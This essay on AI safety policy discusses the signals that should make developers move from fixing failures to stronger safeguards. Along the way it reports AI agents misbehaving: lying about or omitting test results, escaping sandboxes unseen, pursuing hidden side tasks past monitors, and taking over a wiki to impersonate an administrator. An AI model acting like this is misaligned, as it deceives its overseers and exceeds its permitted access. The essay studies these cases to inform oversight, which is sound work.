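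Linking a test score to a probability of harm is the hard part. Campos and colleagues propose asking experts which tasks a model must master to raise the probability of a particular attack by, say, ten percentage points, but they acknowledge that such links are difficult to establish with current methods.

### Six candidate signals

Developers can safely learn from failures only while a system can't do irreversible harm. They use capability tests to estimate whether it can, but these tests stop being informative once models pass nearly all of them. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August, Anthropic said its most concrete tests of AI research ability had begun to saturate in this way, and that it had become less confident in its assessment. Tolerance of fixable failures could end when a developer can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, as with Claude Opus 4.

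Someone also has to notice the failures. Developers can test how well their checks catch them by planting faults and counting how many the checks miss. In a similar test by METR (2026), some agents pursued a second task alongside the assigned one, and another model had to spot them. Detection depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent, so checks that work now may miss more failures with a stronger agent. METR has also tried to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor agents internally.

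A repair is useful only if the failure doesn't return. If developers train a model to stop lying about its test results and it starts leaving out the embarrassing ones, they have changed only the form of the dishonesty. They can check for this by keeping some variations of each failure out of training and testing every later model on them. One recurrence may be bad luck, but several in a row, each in a form that the previous repair didn't cover, would be a good reason to stop relying on repairs.

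Developers who understand their methods should be able to predict roughly how the next model will behave. Before training, they could write down the rates of misbehaviour they expect and give an outsider a copy. The predictions have to be specific enough to be proven wrong. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a good example of such a prediction, though about productivity. The author thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work four times as fast, and said in advance that learning otherwise would radically shorten the author's forecasts.

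Repairs also have to keep up with capabilities. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.5 months, and cautions that the trend could be an artefact of the coding tasks METR chose. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. One possible signal for ending tolerance is a serious failure that takes longer to find and fix than this task length takes to double.

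Finally, people must be able to withdraw a faulty system. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. Withdrawal may be harder for companies that have reorganised their work around AI. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its products and systems, and a typical engineer there adds eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. Anthropic also reports that users of its coding agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

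These figures measure use, which isn't quite the same as dependence. A company could learn more by switching the system off for a few days and recording what stops working.

| Condition at risk | Measure | Who can observe it | Latest reading | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system can't do irreversible harm | Capability tests; whether the developer can rule the ability out | Developer; outside testers with access | METR and Anthropic judged the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models to be low | Tests saturate, and a model may hold back |
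| Checks catch faults | Share of planted faults that get through | Developer; embedded evaluators | A related test by UK AISI: Mythos 5.2 escaped a simulated sandbox unseen in 45% of attempts, up from under 15% for earlier models | Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Repairs last | Failures on variations kept out of training | Developer; evaluators with training records | Sandbox misuse fell from 39% to 3.1%, but newer Claude models still tried to reach outside in 21–32% of scenarios | The failure may return in a form that nobody tests |
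| Developers can predict the next model | Forecasts written before training, compared with results | Anyone, if developers publish the forecasts | Mythos 5 behaved worse than an earlier model's results suggested | Vague forecasts are hard to get wrong |
| Repair keeps up with capability | Time to find and fix a failure, compared with doubling time | Developer; regulators that receive incident reports | Doubling takes about 3.5 months; Anthropic took about seven months to find one break-in | Failures that nobody finds don't count |
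| People can withdraw the system | Work that stops when they switch it off | Users; developer; regulators | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's new code | Heavy use may be easy to replace, and light use may be critical |

Based on the evidence in the table, the condition on repair speed has already failed at least once. The condition on irreversible harm still seems to hold, but the tests used to judge this are becoming less informative.

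### Leading and lagging signals

Leading signals, such as undetected planted faults, wrong forecasts and growing reliance, change before serious harm occurs. Incidents are lagging signals, which change afterwards, and people outside the company may learn of them later still. For example, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board, and on 26 May began impersonating one of its administrators. The public found out in September, although OpenAI seems to have known many months earlier, according to Moody (2026).

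If a stronger demand takes a long time to meet, its trigger has to be a leading signal. Leading signals cause more false alarms, though, because a monitor can miss planted faults for years without anything bad happening. Lagging signals are still useful for checking the leading ones, because a serious incident that happens while every leading signal looks fine shows that developers are measuring the wrong things.

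### When fewer failures are not reassuring

Developers will be tempted to relax when they see less misbehaviour. But what they see depends on two things:

observed rate = true rate × share of failures caught

A fall in the observed failure rate from 4% to 1% could reflect a better model or weaker checks. If the checks catch 80% of failures throughout, the true rate has fallen from 5% to 1.25%. But if the share they catch has dropped from 80% to 20%, the true rate is still 5%.

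Both are plausible because, as Wentworth argued, training can hide faults as well as remove them, and because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

Planted faults can help show whether observed misbehaviour fell because the model improved or because the checks now miss more. If the checks still catch 80% of planted faults, the improvement is more likely to be real. If they now catch only 20%, the fall is very weak evidence of improvement. This test isn't conclusive, since a model may hide its own faults better than testers can hide planted ones. Still, it would be unwise to loosen any safeguard in response to a falling failure rate without also checking the share of planted faults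 caught.

### Whether warning shots change behaviour

A warning shot is a failure that people survive and that reveals a greater danger. Many optimists about iterative deployment expect warning shots to make companies and governments more careful in time.

The events of 2026 give them some support. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the summer's incidents, and that several industry leaders came to favour slowing AI development soon. Governments reacted too. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the White House Accord on Super Intelligence endorsed steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and the United States set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes how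 voters' anger about AI helped define the November midterm elections.

The pessimists can point to how slowly the facts came out. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May, that the company partly admitted it at the end of July, and that outsiders learned only in August that it was much worse than the first announcements implied. People can also disagree about what an incident means. Moody thinks talk of agents going "rogue" makes good headlines but obscures the important issues. Amodei admits that even the Hugging Face attack is easy to dismiss.

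Warning shots clearly changed some behaviour in 2026, but they may not have changed it enough, and a more harmful group of agents might not have left the companies months to react. People can also reinterpret an incident after it happens, which is harder to do if they have agreed beforehand what would count as a warning.

### When the expected loss exceeds the cost

Suppose stronger demands would cost C and prevent an unfixable failure that would cost L. The reasoning is the same as for Claude Opus 4's safeguards. If p is the probability of the failure over the period in question, it is worth moving to the stronger demands when

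p > C/L

Suppose the demands cost $20 billion and a failure would cost $10 trillion. The developer should act if the probability of failure, p, exceeds one in 500. If the demands would leave some risk q in place, the reduction in risk, p − q, must exceed C/L, the cost of the demands divided by the cost of the failure. Demands that removed only half the risk would be worth their cost if p exceeded one in 250.

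All these quantities are hard to estimate. The harm from a delay includes later medicines and ground lost to rivals, as well as the company's lost revenue. It may even be unclear whether the company loses anything. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, though a one-day rise can have many causes.

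To estimate the loss, L, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes borrowing from terrorism insurance. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical attacks, and it could require them to do the same for severe AI disasters. That might work for a long power cut, but it wouldn't help much with human extinction. If C could be anywhere from $5 billion to $50 billion and L from $1 trillion to $100 trillion, the threshold is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 20.

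The probability is even harder to estimate. Cotra thinks it is difficult to bound the risk with confidence even over a few months, because nobody knows whether AI-driven research will suddenly produce far more capable systems.

Not knowing p isn't a reason to wait, however. If a developer thinks p is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 50, its average is about one in 100, well above one in 500. Almost all of that average comes from the higher estimate, so the developer can't ignore it just because the lower one is equally plausible. Waiting makes sense only if better evidence will arrive soon and the failure is unlikely to happen before then.

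### Allowing for lead time

The rule so far assumes that developers can meet the stronger demands immediately. In reality, they may need a long time to write a safety case or build better monitors, and models keep improving while they do. If the guarantee takes T months to build and ability doubles every D months, the trigger has to sit at

dangerous level ÷ 2^(T/D)

If, for example, the guarantee takes 12 months to build and ability doubles every four months, ability will double three times before the guarantee is ready, so the trigger must be one-eighth of the dangerous level.

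If, for example, the danger began when agents could finish projects that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the trigger would be 250 hours. Today's best agents manage some tasks of about 40 hours, so they would reach the trigger in ten or eleven months. If the danger instead began at 320 hours, or two working months, they would be at the trigger now. Nobody knows whether either figure is close to the truth, and task length is only a rough proxy for the ability to do harm.

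Small changes to the assumptions change the trigger substantially. With the 3.5-month doubling time from *METR Time Horizons*, it drops from one-eighth to about one-eleventh. If ability doubles every four months but people take three months to notice and agree that a model has reached the trigger, the trigger has to be about one-thirteenth. The formula also assumes steady growth, so it would give too little warning if AI sped up its own development.

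Developers can move the trigger closer to the dangerous level by preparing earlier. Campos and colleagues recommend that, before the final training run begins, developers model the risks, set thresholds and predict which safeguards they'll need. If this cut the remaining work from 12 months to four, the trigger could be set at half the dangerous level.

Governments also need lead time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, because they move so slowly. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about a year after it was signed, and on the illustrative figures, ability would grow roughly eightfold in that time.

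### Two essays on pacing

Anthropic's recent decisions show how a developer can respond to such signals without agreeing on all of them in advance. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that pausing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He says that slowing down to study the 2023 models would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

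Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

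The faster progress was a leading signal that capabilities might grow faster than developers could fix failures, and the attack was a lagging signal of the same problem. Amodei thought that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

He set out three steps: evaluators embedded in every frontier company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. In November, he proposed that laws should also require risk assessments and independent testing, and allow the government to block dangerous models. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors.

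Anthropic has begun doing some of this voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment first. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Lotz also reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research.

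Anthropic is also transferring more than 100 people to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens of technical staff it had already moved, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

The AI Futures Project welcomed the essay but thought Anthropic's steps were too small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's estimate that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. If ability doubles every four months, it grows about 27% in six weeks but only 1–2% in two or three days.

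The waiting period has a larger effect in the project's model. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain.

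The estimate of two to three days measures only how much later danger arrives. The delay also allows time for safety work, and six weeks of it by a large team could make the next model safer even if dangerous capabilities came almost as soon. But the delay gives the rest of the world hardly any extra time to prepare.

A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be ready to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably produce a whistleblower. Embedded evaluators should be able to settle such questions.

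Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how to slow down. CyberScoop reports that Amodei prefers to block models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities, because this gives companies a reason to build safer technology. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Amodei's approach requires someone to judge whether safeguards are good enough, which is difficult while the science is immature. A cap avoids that judgement but slows careful and careless developers alike.

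In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts the plan's underlying assumption that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he thinks that even the high standard Anthropic wants others to copy is woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

### The case against slowing

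Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether. He thinks a halt is infeasible, would delay great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In June, Anthropic said it would slow or pause only if rival companies verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. The six-week delay goes slightly further, since Anthropic began it alone.

Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, supports preparing to slow down but lists several ways slowing down could backfire. An international agreement could concentrate power over AI in a few hands or give up ground to authoritarian governments. A badly run slowdown could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Unused improvements could also pile up, and society would then have to adapt to them all at once.

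Anthropic's argument against pausing alone can apply to countries too. In Carlsmith's example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its rival does. If the rival is certain to rush, slowing down raises the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. In the earlier formula, q is then higher than p, so meeting the demands wouldn't be worthwhile even if doing so required no other sacrifice.

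If neither country rushes, the risk in Carlsmith's example is only 10%, and now a country that starts rushing raises its own risk by 40 percentage points. Each country therefore has good reason to go slowly as long as the other does. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best to cooperate if the other cooperates. An agreement that both sides can verify may then be enough, because neither gains by breaking it, but only if both governments take the danger seriously.

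The AI Futures Project goes further, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international deal. It would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then resume as slowly as it safely could if negotiations failed. Carlsmith stresses "building the brakes", or developing the ability to slow down if stronger evidence shows a need to. This position is easier to defend under uncertainty, but brakes also take time to build, so the lead-time calculation applies to them.

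### Who should read the signals

Developers know the most about their models, but they also have the strongest reasons to interpret the evidence favourably. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic, in the private version of its August risk report, estimated the research speed-up at just below two but called a higher figure plausible. Anthropic also thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so its public claim of less than two was defensible, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

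An earlier case shows how weak a developer's evidence can be. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, so other readers couldn't have checked the conclusion. Campos and colleagues also warn that managers at each level of a company have an incentive to pass on good news and filter out bad.

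Embedded evaluators could correct some of this. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access, and Amodei compares the arrangement to having supervisors work inside banks. But access doesn't make measurement easy. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR had spent 11 weeks examining the acceleration at Anthropic before this arrangement, and that its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR also depends on companies for access to their models.

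Cotra, who works at METR, thinks people talk too much about verifying companies' safety claims, because most of those claims are too vague to verify. Evaluators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Outside scientists, who have much less to gain from moving fast than the companies' staff do, could then judge both the evaluators and the companies.

Neither developers nor evaluators have the authority to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Campos and colleagues would leave that decision to regulators, as the United States does with aircraft. Carlsmith would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that a system met clear safety standards. Amodei suggests that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is warranted. Lifland agrees that the government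 should be able to block models. He expects many disputed judgements, but prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

A national regulator can't see what happens in other countries. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would open nearly all their AI research to each other. Each could then object to the other's work and propose banning it. The plan would take far more trust than either government has shown.

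It would probably be best for developers to take the measurements, embedded evaluators to check and publish them, and a regulator with enforcement power to set the limits. Acting a little early usually does much less harm than acting too late, so in close calls the regulator could treat a trigger as met whenever the plausible range of a measurement includes it. Under that rule, Anthropic would have met its research threshold in August, about three months before it said it had. The rule would also give developers a reason to measure more precisely, because a wide range would be more likely to include the trigger.
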